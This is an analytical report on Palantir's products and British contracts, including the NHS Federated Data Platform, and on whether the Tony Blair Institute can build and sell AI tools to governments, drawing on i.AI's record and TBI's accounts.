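Palantir's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with American regulators in February 2026, describes four main products. Foundry, the general-purpose one, cleans and connects a customer's data and gives staff tools to analyse it and build applications. Gotham, which is mainly for armed forces and intelligence agencies, combines information from sensors and other sources so that commanders can follow a battle and plan missions. The Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, which Palantir began deploying in 2023, connects large language models to a customer's data. Apollo installs and updates the other three, whether they run in the cloud or on the customer's own machines.

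Palantir does not make the language models in AIP. Customers choose from commercial models and open-source ones, which they can run themselves. AIP resembles the Incubator's planned tools in this respect. They differ mainly in how much data the model can reach and what it can do with that data.

### How the software works

The House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) gives the example of scheduling an operation. Staff may have to check several hospital systems to find out what the patient needs and which operating theatres are free. The same example, with some invented details, shows what Palantir's software adds.

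Engineers first connect the systems that hold the waiting list, the theatre timetable and the staff rota. They correct inconsistencies, such as two systems that give the same surgeon different codes. The software records where each piece of data came from and every change to it, so staff can trace a wrong figure to its source.

The engineers then build what Palantir calls the ontology, which organises the data around the real things it describes. In a hospital, a patient who was a row in one table and a reference number in another becomes a single "patient", linked to an operation, a surgeon and an operating theatre. The ontology also contains calculations, such as how long the operation will probably take, and actions, such as booking a slot. Staff can use these actions to change the hospital's plans from the same screen, whereas an ordinary dashboard would only show them that a theatre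 was empty.

Administrators can limit access to data by a person's job, by the purpose of the search and by time. The limits also apply to any analysis that uses the data, so someone who may not open a set of records cannot open a colleague's chart of them either. The software logs what users do.

Such a log deters misuse only if somebody acts on it. Prospect's *How Palantir infiltrated the state* (2025) repeats a story from Max Chafkin's biography of Peter Thiel, one of Palantir's founders. An unnamed former engineer recalled government clients suggesting that they could use the software to look up ex-girlfriends. Palantir's staff reminded them that the software logged every search, and then let them go ahead.

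Applications run on top of the ontology. One might show a hospital manager next week's empty operating theatre slots and the patients who could fill them. With AIP, a language model can use the same data and actions. It might propose a patient for a cancelled slot and wait for staff to approve the booking. The customer decides which actions the model may take and where a person has to check them.

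Palantir also sends engineers to work inside the customer's organisation. It says its developers need to experience customers' problems first-hand, and that they pick up ideas for new products there. Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator who found the approach compelling, in which a small team enters a "messy environment", connects its separate systems and delivers a working platform within months. The commentator called Palantir a "category of one" and doubted that many imitators could match it.

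The difficulty of this work protects Palantir from new competitors. In its annual report, Palantir says it seeks out projects with high installation costs, long sales cycles and a serious risk of failure, because smaller technology companies often cannot afford to bid for them. It cites an American military department that spent more than $1 billion on a new system and never received it. Palantir has an obvious interest in telling such stories.

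### The size of the business

Palantir had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, 54 per cent of it from governments. It had 954 customers at the end of that year, and its twenty largest paid an average of $93.9 million each.

Palantir's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was almost double that of a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). Commercial customers supplied $1.168 billion of the $2.313 billion total, according to a report on a Chinese financial news site (金融界, 2026, *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会*). That leaves about $1.145 billion, or 49.5 per cent, from governments. In the United States, sales to companies overtook sales to government for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*). Palantir is therefore no longer mainly a government supplier, although its government work is still growing.

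Palantir has a fairly small workforce. Morningstar's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, an investment research profile, lists 4,634 employees, which works out to a little under $1 million of 2025 revenue per employee. The equivalent figure for TBI in 2024 was about $205,000. Software may appeal to TBI partly because a company can sell the same product many times, whereas advisers can work for only so many governments at once.

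### What Britain has bought

Britain is a useful case because journalists, campaigners and MPs have examined Palantir's work there in detail. In *Revealed*, published in October on the news site The Nerve, Colbert (2026) counted at least £992 million that the British state had spent or agreed to spend with the company since 2014. The count draws on freedom of information replies, departments' spending records and newly reported contracts. In January, Cadwalladr, Young and Colbert (2026) had found £670 million across at least 34 contracts.

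The total includes £196 million of Ministry of Defence spending between April 2021 and 2026, £7.8 million from police forces, and new contracts with the Home Office, the financial regulator and the body that runs the energy system. The government had not yet paid about £372 million of it. Colbert attributes that sum to two contracts, and his figures show how it breaks down:

£240.6 million (a defence contract) + £131.6 million (the rest of the NHS contract) = £372.2 million

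The second part assumes that the NHS will spend the full £330 million on its contract. It spent £198.4 million in the first two years, but ministers have since decided to end the contract two years before its maximum term, so the final bill could be lower.

The Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir the £240.6 million contract in December 2025 without a competition. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, reported that the ministry had neither published the contract within the 90 days the law allows nor given a legal reason for withholding it. The ministry blamed an "admin error". Amin was writing for Democracy for Sale, the newsletter that first reported TBI's plan.

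### The NHS Federated Data Platform

Palantir's best-known British contract is for the NHS Federated Data Platform. NHS England, which runs England's health service, awarded it in November 2023 to a group of companies led by Palantir. The contract began in March 2024 and could have lasted seven years.

The platform is "federated" because each participating hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, has its own version and controls the data in it. There is no central database of everyone's records. NHS England has a national version for planning, and trusts remove names and NHS numbers before they share data with it. The software runs on top of existing systems, and patient records stay where they were. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform explained* gives waiting lists and discharge planning as examples of what the platform's applications are used for.

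Palantir says the platform has enabled 110,000 additional operations and a 6.8 per cent increase in cancer diagnoses, according to Business Chief's *Palantir Faces Backlash Over £600m UK Government Contracts*. But hospitals may do more operations because they have more money or staff, and the statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, warned that there was no evidence for a similar claim of 117,000 extra operations. The government's projects authority rated the programme "green", or on track, in July 2025, though a project can be on schedule without helping patients much.

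It is unclear how many hospitals use the platform. By June 2026, 168 trusts had signed up, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). NHS England published a list of 137 trusts that it described as "live" and "realising benefits". The campaign group Medact sent freedom of information requests to every English hospital trust, and The Guardian reported from the replies that 29 of the listed trusts used little or none of the platform. Some told Medact they were not running it, and one ruled out ever doing so.

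NHS England then deleted the list and replaced it with a vaguer page about "real results", according to Stanciuc's (2026) article of 12 November, *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list*. The 29 trusts are about a fifth of the list. NHS England had counted hospitals that barely used the system as beneficiaries, though the trusts' replies do not show that the software fails where staff use it.

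Four days later, the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would end in March 2029. The government could have left in March 2027, so this extended the contract by two years. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and promised a new tender in the second half of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Palantir welcomed the decision as "good news for patients and for the NHS".

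Campaigners disagreed about the government's decision to end the FDP contract in 2029. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated it. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, written for the legal campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) objected that ministers could have ended the contract sooner and had given Palantir two more years.

Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, but its final report is not due until 2029. Frith expects the tender to take 18 months, so the government may have to choose the next supplier before it knows how well the present system worked.

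### Why people object to Palantir

Many of the objections to Palantir concern its other customers. American immigration officers have reportedly used its software to track people for deportation. *Palantir and the rule of law* (Piper, 2025) reports that former employees published a letter in May 2025 protesting against this use of technology they had helped to build. Palantir has also agreed to supply Israel with technology for "war-related missions", and it works for NATO and Ukraine's armed forces. Supporters may admire the company for its work for Ukraine, but critics of its NHS contract think a company that does any military work is a poor partner for a health service that relies on patients' trust.

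The founders' politics add to the distrust. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and in 2023 he compared British affection for the NHS to Stockholm syndrome. Alex Karp, the chief executive, supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 American election, but he argues for a close union between the software industry and the state, particularly in defence. Medact's *Palantir Briefing March 2026* (2026) quotes a letter to shareholders in which he said he wanted all large institutions in America and allied countries to run significant parts of their operations on Palantir.

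The health service could suffer even if Palantir never misuses any data, because patients who distrust the company may refuse to share their records. The House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee gave this as a reason to drop the platform, as Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026) reported in July. NHS England had added to the trust problem by wrongly describing who could access data in part of the system. A minister apologised for the error in June, according to Digital Health News' *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, but said that the contract's safeguards still let the NHS check who had used which data.

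Two unnamed senior engineers who work with the Ministry of Defence called Palantir a threat to national security (Young and Cadwalladr, 2026). They know the software, but readers cannot check their credentials or motives.

Palantir replies that customers' data belongs to the customers. It says in its annual report that it does not collect, mine or sell data, and builds privacy controls into its products. The NHS contract forbids Palantir to market NHS data or use it to train AI models. Former staff told Prospect that people do not worry about Microsoft stealing their spreadsheets, but Prospect points out that Microsoft, unlike Palantir, does not usually send engineers to watch customers use its software.

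Palantir's British head, Louis Mosley, told MPs in July 2025 that the company does not "pick and choose" which government policies to support, and exists to help elected governments carry out their mandates. Less than three months later he said Palantir would not bid for work on the government's digital identity scheme, an idea TBI had long campaigned for, because the scheme had not been in the governing party's manifesto. The two statements are compatible if a mandate means a manifesto promise, but Palantir then has to judge which policies have a mandate.

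Preet Kaur Gill, a British health minister, gave a narrower defence, telling the same committee that the NHS cannot choose suppliers based on political preference (McDonald, 2026, *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir*).

### Vendor lock-in

Vendor lock-in is a customer's dependence on a supplier that has become too costly or disruptive to replace. With software like Foundry, it builds up gradually. The customer pays engineers to connect its databases and build the ontology. Staff then create and get used to applications that work only on that platform. Even if a rival offered a lower price, the customer would have to rebuild the applications, retrain people and run two systems during the change.

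Palantir's work with the NHS began in March 2020, when the company volunteered to help build a store of Covid-19 data at no charge. That December it won a two-year contract worth £23.5 million to continue the work, and the £330 million platform followed in 2023. Mosley told MPs that the approach was like a magazine subscription, with the first few issues free or at a discount. Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer in 2020, told MPs that accepting such offers was "usually a mistake that we repent of later".

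An existing supplier also has an advantage in winning new work. American immigration officials said they chose Palantir for a tracking system partly because they already used its software elsewhere, which made the new system easier to install.

NHS England sets out its protections in its *Contract explainer*. It committed to only three years at first, it can export its data at any time, and the contract has terms for moving to another supplier. NHS staff develop and run many of the national applications themselves. NHS England also says that it owns the products its staff have built and the ontology it commissioned, which it calls the Canonical Data Model. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry.

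An MP gave a very different account in a debate in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th April 2026* (2026). The MP said that the NHS was paying for a subscription that would leave it with no software or intellectual property, and that under the contract even specially written software belonged to the supplier. NHS England's account contradicts that last point. But even if NHS England is right and it owns the applications, staff who took the data and designs to a new supplier would probably have to rebuild much of what they had made to work on Foundry.

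The extension suggests leaving is slow but possible. Two parliamentary committees had urged the government not to extend the contract, and campaigners argued the NHS could wind it down safely in 2027. Ministers still wanted two more years. Frith himself said the NHS must avoid "over-dependence" and should not be tied to any single technology in future.

### How TBI's plan compares

The figures for TBI in the table cover the whole institute, because it does not publish separate ones for the Incubator.

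| | Palantir | TBI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Operational records from the customer's own systems, often updated continuously | Policies, reports and performance figures that a government agrees to share |
| Function | Connects data, runs applications on it and lets staff take action through them | Would advise leaders on decisions and draft policy proposals |
| Users | Soldiers, analysts, hospital staff and factory workers, as well as managers | Political leaders and the officials around them |
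| Security clearance | Works for intelligence agencies and Britain's nuclear weapons agency, so some staff presumably need it | Nothing public about the Incubator's staff |
| Staff | 4,634 | 786 on average in 2024 |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion in 2025, and $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone | $161.3 million in 2024, before the Incubator opened |
| Finished products | Four main products, with 954 customers at the end of 2025 | None announced by early December 2026 |

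At its latest rate, Palantir earns more in a week than TBI did in all of 2024. TBI could still compete for a particular contract, since a president's office might need only a small tool. Whether the two would be selling the same thing matters more than the difference in size.

TBI's plan resembles Palantir's business in some ways. Both organisations want governments to make decisions with the help of AI, and both would use language models from other companies. TBI already places advisers inside governments, much as Palantir places engineers, and its advisers may know a leader's office better. Palantir calls Gotham and Foundry, two products it has already sold, "central operating systems" for its customers. TBI also promises "a new operating system for the state", but it means a general programme for reforming government.

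TBI and Palantir also seem likely to compete in only some markets. Outside the United States, Palantir works only with organisations in countries allied to the West, according to Morningstar. TBI advises several African governments that may be too small or too poor to interest Palantir, as well as richer Gulf states that could afford either.

The comparison with Palantir fails because the two kinds of software have to do different things. The policy black box could work from a folder of documents, and nobody's operation would depend on it. A system like the Federated Data Platform has to draw on many hospital databases, keep each patient's details from people who should not see them, and work every day. Most of the effort goes into those tasks, which are still necessary even with a good language model.

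The delivery dashboard would come closer to Palantir's business, because it needs regular figures from ministries. If an official uploaded these once a month, the dashboard would be a better version of the delivery unit's old note to the prime minister. If TBI connected the dashboard directly to the ministries' systems, TBI would face many of the problems that Foundry is designed to solve. TBI's January 2026 job advert mentioned operational data, but retrieving that data for a model falls short of running software that a hospital or an army uses to act.

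One advantage of a modest tool is that customers should find it easier to leave. A government could give the same documents to another supplier's software, with far less to rebuild than the NHS would have if it left Palantir. But this would also make it harder for TBI to keep its customers. Palantir's existing customers may not need the tool at all, because AIP can already work with documents as well as databases. A government that has AIP could probably build its own version of the policy black box.

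## Can a think tank build and sell this kind of software?

TBI could probably build the tools insiders described, because small teams in the British government have already built similar ones. Selling them looks harder, because the big AI companies now supply governments directly and a government with a few good engineers can make simple tools for itself.

### The objection from inside TBI

The former employee who called the plan "insane" asked what would stop OpenAI or another company from doing the same. TBI would have to rent a language model from one of these companies, so its supplier could become its competitor. The supplier could add a briefing tool for leaders to a product the government already used, and charge little or nothing extra. TBI would then have to persuade a president's office to buy, approve and learn a second system.

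TBI also has little experience of making software. Another former employee told Geoghegan and colleagues that it used to work more like a consultancy. Oracle developed the vaccination system that it and TBI launched in 2020. Unlike a consultancy, which can move on when a project ends, a software supplier has to fix faults and update its product for as long as anyone uses it.

The employee who thought the plan was insane would have preferred a partnership. A technology company could then pay the engineers while TBI contributed its contacts and knowledge of government. TBI might not own the intellectual property, which would limit its freedom to license the product to others, but TBI would lose much less if nobody bought it.

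"Building tools is a lot harder than selling PowerPoints," Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries told the reporters, adding that it also earns a much lower return without scale. If a hypothetical tool costs £2 million a year to develop and maintain, 20 customers can cover that by paying £100,000 each, but two would have to pay £1 million each. Slides need no maintenance, and the client pays for the hours spent making them.

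Coldicutt added that even OpenAI was still working out how to make money from AI. That is less of a worry for TBI, which would not have to pay to train a model.

### The supporters' case

Supporters inside TBI say that it understands government better than technology companies do. Gilbert's November 2026 article gives an idea of the knowledge they mean, although it is not about TBI's products. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split up the probation service and gave 21 private companies contracts that paid by results. Gilbert points out that reoffending figures take two years to arrive and that nobody could attribute them to a particular company, so the ministry could not properly measure the results it was paying for.

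An engineer who had never worked in government might build a dashboard around the official reoffending rate, while someone with Gilbert's experience would look for an indicator available sooner. But AI companies can hire former officials too, and a government's own staff know its problems best.

TBI's access to leaders is harder to copy. In July 2026 Blair visited Ethiopia's state AI institute and discussed public services with its managers, according to allAfrica's *Tony Blair Backs Ai-Driven Public Service Reform* (2026). Few software start-ups could arrange such a meeting, though it does not guarantee a contract.

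TBI talks to the people who could approve a purchase. That access matters because a useful tool can still fail to find a buyer. A writer for ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, built a chatbot for American government policy. Users liked it, but when asked what they would pay, they said the government should buy it for them. The writer was spending $30 a day to run the chatbot and shut it down after a $1,500 bill.

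At least one other adviser to governments has also started building AI tools. *How we built an AI colleague for the GovTech Barbados team* (2026) describes work by the consultancy Public Digital for a government client.

### i.AI as a precedent

The closest test of these arguments is i.AI, which Gilbert directed until January 2025. The British government set it up in November 2023 to build AI tools for the public sector, mostly on top of outside companies' language models. i.AI had an easier task than TBI would, because it belonged to the government it built tools for and did not have to make a profit.

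i.AI still struggled to recruit. Ministers promised 70 staff in February 2024, but it had only 46 in June 2025, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. In a freedom of information reply, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), blamed the shortfall mainly on recruitment delays. DSIT also said it did not recognise the claims about hiring issues, and a person familiar with the matter said recent adverts had attracted nearly 250 applications. The trouble may have been slow hiring more than a lack of interest.

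Pay was another disadvantage for i.AI, where the average salary was £67,300, almost double the civil service median but far below what AI companies offer. TBI can pay more, and insiders say the top earners in its AI Incubator make up to £370,000. Some engineers will also accept less for work they find interesting, as a Downing Street official told a conference held by AI Engineer. TBI can probably hire the engineers it needs, but their high salaries make Coldicutt's point about scale more pressing.

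By 2026 i.AI's products had fared very differently.

| i.AI tool | Purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Redbox | Summarises documents and drafts briefings | Closed, but one department runs its own version |
| Parlex | Searches decades of parliamentary debates | Closed |
| Caddy | Helps Citizens Advice staff answer questions | Closed |
| Medguard | Supports pharmacists | Closed |
| Consult | Sorts responses to public consultations | Working with a few consultations, with a wider launch planned for 2027 |
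| Extract | Turns old planning documents into digital data | Open to every planning authority in England since June |

Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, confirmed the closures in a letter to MPs. He wrote that several of the tools were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", as Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported. The tools were closed despite good early results. In Caddy's first trials, advisers could use 80 per cent of its answers without revision, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

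### Why the government wound down Redbox

Redbox was a chat assistant that gave civil servants an approved way to use language models. DSIT's *Redbox* explains that the models came from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that i.AI held one large account with its suppliers so that officials did not need their own. At its peak, 5,330 officials used the assistant.

Then Microsoft and others added similar assistants to software that officials already had. These often came as part of existing deals, according to DSIT's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, so the department stopped developing Redbox and moved its engineers to other tools. The Government Digital Service (GDS, 2025) had tried Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, with 20,000 government employees in late 2024, nearly four times Redbox's peak number of users.

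This is almost exactly what the former TBI employee feared. A small team built something useful, and a large company then supplied much the same thing through a contract the government already had. Redbox lost even though its makers worked inside the government and it was free for users.

One branch of Redbox survived by becoming more specialised. The Department for Business and Trade took i.AI's code in 2024 and had it running within a month. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department then replaced the blank chat box with tools for particular jobs, such as checking the arguments and evidence in papers for ministers and extracting information about companies from internal databases. The paper argues that the most valuable AI tools in government are not the most general ones.

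If they are right, TBI's delivery dashboard has better prospects than its policy black box. The dashboard would depend on a particular government's figures and routines, which a general assistant does not have. An official can already get something like the black box from a commercial chatbot. Many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones anyway, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*

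### What the evaluations found

Consult is the i.AI tool with the most published evidence. Policy staff approve a list of themes for each consultation question, and a language model assigns one or more themes to every response. In the largest test, described in i.AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions from a consultation on disability benefits.

For most responses, one reviewer checked the themes Consult had chosen and corrected them where necessary. Reviewers changed nothing in 73 per cent of cases. For a smaller set of 17,000 responses, i.AI asked two people to review the themes separately, and they gave identical answers 65 per cent of the time.

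The evaluators also calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses themes or adds wrong ones. If a reviewer chooses themes A, B and C and the tool chooses only A and B, the score is 0.8. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 for the pairs of reviewers against each other.

From this i.AI concluded that Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to one another. But the reviewers all saw Consult's answers first, which biases the comparison in its favour. Suppose two reviewers each leave 73 per cent of its answers unchanged, and their corrections are unrelated. Both will leave the same answer unchanged only about 53 per cent of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make the same corrections, they will agree with Consult more than with each other. This holds even if they accepted many of its answers out of haste, which is possible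 given that the median review took 19 seconds.

Consult did worse at first on responses from an organised campaign. It scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next round, which used one reviewer per response, its score rose to 0.86, and i.AI did not explain the increase.

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, used a stricter method to evaluate a similar tool. In one test, they compared the tool's answers with an analysis by people who had not seen them. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

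Consult also appears to save money. It sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The usual method can cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to i.AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The £240 covers running the tool but not the salaries of the people who built it.

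The results for Extract are more modest. After research with over 30 planning authorities, i.AI estimated in *Insights* that Extract could halve the time councils spend creating digital records, as long as staff corrected its drafts. That would save an average council about 255 hours of work, according to the government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*.

These results support one point made by TBI's supporters, that a small team renting its language models can make tools that work. But councils get Extract free, as the housing ministry (MHCLG) states in *Extract is here* (2026), so its success does not show that they would pay for it. Gilbert's part in the record is also limited. Redbox and the work on consultations began while she was in charge, but i.AI published the evaluations, closed Redbox and launched Extract after she had left.

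### What the AI companies sell to governments

Microsoft has the easiest route into government, because so many officials already use its software. OpenAI has competed on price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the American government, announced that each federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. Anthropic made a similar offer days later. TBI could not afford to match these introductory prices for long.

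Anthropic also supplies the model for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that GDS built to answer questions from the British government's website. Newer models and GDS's own work raised its accuracy from 76 to 90 per cent, according to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of an article in The Register. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which users found too slow. In March 2026 GDS was also finishing a pilot of a separate GOV.UK assistant developed with Anthropic, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

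Google has become more closely involved in one public service, planning. In February 2026 the British government hired Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Faculty to develop an assistant for planning officers. It summarises homeowners' applications and gives officers an initial assessment to consider. The aim is to cut decision times from more than eight weeks to about four, according to i.AI's *Building better planning*, and three councils began trials in May. The contract is worth £8.2 million, according to MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026).

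The planning contract is awkward for TBI's strategy because it suggests that AI companies will build specialised tools for governments as well as general assistants. The government also chose a partnership even though i.AI has its own engineers. One of the partners, Faculty, co-wrote TBI's 2024 report on AI in government.

None of these products is a delivery dashboard for a president, so TBI may still find a gap in the market. But more competitors are likely. On 31 August 2026 the British government opened the first contests under a £100 million scheme for British AI start-ups. The contests cover NHS productivity, more efficient computing, AI for defence, and the security of AI agents. The scheme offers to pay some firms in advance, because small companies often lose public contracts for lack of turnover, cash reserves or a track record, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition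 to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026).

Winners will keep the intellectual property they create so that they can sell their products elsewhere. The former employee dismissed the same reasoning at TBI as a "weird obsession". Owning a product makes sense for a company that can find many buyers, but TBI has not yet announced any.

### How coding agents change the cost

AI coding agents have weakened the argument that TBI is too small to build software. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads the existing code, writes changes, runs tests and corrects its mistakes. One developer can supervise several agents at once.

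In a pilot at Britain's environment department, AI tools helped staff do nine months of work on old code in four weeks, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents.

*How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026) puts the yearly cost of an i.AI engineer at £163,000 to £178,000, including pension and overheads. At the lower figure, nine months of one engineer's time costs about £122,000 and four weeks about £12,500, not counting the AI tools.

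The pilot started from existing software, which is a big advantage because developers can compare the new code's behaviour with the old code's. TBI would have no such reference for a new kind of tool. Its engineers would first have to find out what a president's office needs, and an agent cannot determine that for them.

The same agents are available to everyone else. A rival that sees TBI's dashboard at a conference, or a client with a few engineers, could build something similar in weeks. Downing Street's data science team has already made its own dashboard. Some of the code is also free. Liam Wilkinson of i.AI invited Californian officials to "steal our code with pride", according to the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is Building AI for the Public Good* (2026). Both TBI and its customers could borrow from i.AI.

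Governments may decide they don't need an outside supplier. Wani, who helped write a guide to i.AI for other countries, argues that hiring engineers costs less than using consultants. By his rough estimate, a consultant from one of the four largest firms costs £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days. But poorer governments, which are among TBI's existing clients, may not be able to recruit such engineers.

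### The costs that remain

Someone must still be responsible for code that is cheaper to produce. DSIT's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* describes British government guidance that tells developers to understand code from an AI assistant thoroughly and take responsibility for it as if they had written every line. TBI would need engineers with time to check what the agents produce.

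Security approval takes longer still. Before a leader's office uploads cabinet papers, it will want to know where TBI stores them, who can read them and what the model's supplier keeps. TBI would have to satisfy each government separately. It would also have to test whether hostile users could trick the tool into revealing information. GDS tested GOV.UK Chat against 508 such attempts, even though that chatbot mainly deals with public information.

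Extract shows how long all this can take. In *Leading AI product innovation on planning.data.gov.uk* (2026), the outside firm Boring Magic says it conceived the tool and coordinated the work from November 2024. The national launch came 19 months later. Much of that time presumably went on testing the tool with councils and making it reliable.

After a year of AI projects across the British government, GDS found that departments could run pilots well but that expanding them was slow and expensive. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) attributes this to poor data, procurement rules and the difficulty of proving a tool's value early on. Departments also kept duplicating one another's work. Coding agents could worsen this by making it easier for each department to build its own version.

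Procurement is slow partly because the rules are unsettled. In May 2026 DSIT told MPs that it needed until autumn or later to finish most of the improvements they had requested, including work on how government buys AI, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). TBI's turnover would help it pass the financial checks that exclude many start-ups, but its lack of a record in software would count against it.

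Buyers care about a supplier's finances because the supplier may be liable if something goes wrong, for example if a tool leaks a cabinet paper or gives a president a false figure that leads to a bad decision. A large technology company can absorb a claim or a long legal dispute more easily than TBI could. TBI could limit its liability in the contract, but the customer would then carry more of the risk.

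Customers need support for as long as they use the product. Staff need training, ministries change their spreadsheets, and suppliers replace their models with new ones that may respond differently to the same instructions. TBI already has advisers in many leaders' offices who could do some of this work. But if every new customer needs its own advisers and its own adapted tool, TBI's costs will rise with each sale, and it will not get the scale that Coldicutt says software needs.

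## How is the plan being paid for?

TBI has not published what its AI Incubator costs or who pays for it. Unnamed insiders say Larry Ellison was going to fund it but decided not to, so TBI took money from elsewhere in the organisation. TBI's latest available accounts stop before the Incubator opened, but they indicate that TBI had little money to spare.

### What the accounts show

TBI's turnover almost doubled between 2021 and 2024, and its spending rose even faster. The table combines TBI's summary of its 2024 accounts with its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024) and *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2022* (2023). Turnover and expenses for 2021 and 2022, and reserves for 2021, are calculated from the yearly changes TBI reported.

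| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | $81.2m | $121.2m | $145.3m | $161.3m |
| Operating expenses | $60.9m | $95.2m | $152.7m | $163m |
| Result after tax and currency effects | $17.0m surplus | $16.8m surplus | $2.2m deficit | $4.3m deficit |
| Reserves at the end of the year | $22.8m | $39.6m | $37.4m | $33.1m |
| Average number of staff | 337 | 514 | 719 | 786 |

Excluding tax and currency movements, TBI's deficit shrank from $7.3 million in 2023 to $1.2 million in 2024. Its total deficit almost doubled because those movements reduced the 2023 deficit by $5.1 million but added $3.1 million to the 2024 one. Geoghegan and colleagues reported the 2024 total as a £3.2 million loss.

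The reserves matter more for the Incubator. At the 2024 rate of spending, $33.1 million would keep TBI going for between ten and eleven weeks. Its cash also fell, from $47.1 million at the end of 2022 to $34.9 million at the end of 2024. That balance would not cover many years of losses on software, though TBI calls it "healthy" and an organisation with dependable donors and clients can manage on it.

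The 2025 accounts would be the first to include the Incubator. British private companies normally have nine months after their financial year ends to file accounts, so TBI's were due by 30 September 2026. Five days before that deadline, Amin and Geoghegan still described the 2024 accounts as TBI's latest in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*. The 2025 accounts do not appear to be on TBI's website as of early December, and it is unclear whether TBI has filed them. TBI usually files in early October, according to its filing history at Companies House, the official register, though its 2019 accounts did not arrive until January 2021, during the pandemic.

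Even the 2025 accounts may not show what the Incubator costs, because TBI publishes one set of figures for the whole group and has no obvious reason to report a single team separately. The accounts should at least show whether staff costs rose or fell in the year of the layoffs, and how much of its reserves TBI used.

### How much Larry Ellison has given

Ellison's personal foundation has donated or pledged at least £257 million to TBI since 2021, according to Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*. Some reports use dollars instead, and not all of them separate what he has paid from what he has promised. The clearest breakdown is in Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, a version of the same investigation that a Brazilian newsroom published. It gives $130 million for 2021 to 2023 and a further $218 million in pledges since then:

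$130 million + $218 million = $348 million

The donations and pledges are worth £257 million at an exchange rate of about $1.35 to the pound, or £278 million at $1.25.

The Guardian reported in April 2025 that the foundation had given more than £52 million (about $65 million) in 2023 alone. That leaves a similar amount for the previous two years combined.

| Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
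| 2021 and 2022 | About $65 million | Donated |
| 2023 | About $65 million | Donated |
| After 2023 | $218 million | Pledged |
| Total | $348 million (£257 million) | |

There appears to be no public timetable for paying the $218 million, so it is impossible to tell how much of it TBI has received. If TBI counted the earlier donations as turnover in the years they arrived, those donations made up about 37 per cent of its turnover from 2021 to 2023. Ellison may be one of many major funders, as TBI says, but few organisations could easily replace a donor who gives that much.

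### The funding that reportedly fell through

Geoghegan and colleagues' sources did not say how much Ellison was going to give the Incubator. The Guardian had reported his large pledge by April 2025, around when the Incubator opened. In January 2026, the reporters still gave his total as £257 million. He may have kept his general promise to TBI and refused only to pay for this project, or the reporters may not have had a newer figure.

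The sources also did not say which part of TBI the replacement money came from. TBI gets income from governments and other donors, and from its corporate membership scheme. It says this mix lets it "invest flexibly in the areas of greatest need and opportunity". Moving money between teams would be a normal use of that flexibility.

Some of TBI's money is harder to redirect. In November 2025, the Gates Foundation committed $350,000 over 25 months for TBI to strengthen Ethiopia's state AI institute, particularly its work on health. TBI presumably could not spend that grant on a dashboard to sell to someone else. Benedict Macon-Cooney, who now helps to lead the Incubator, has said that TBI's "donations are ringfenced", meaning set aside for particular purposes. If this applies to all of Ellison's money, TBI would have had to pay for the Incubator from other income or reserves.

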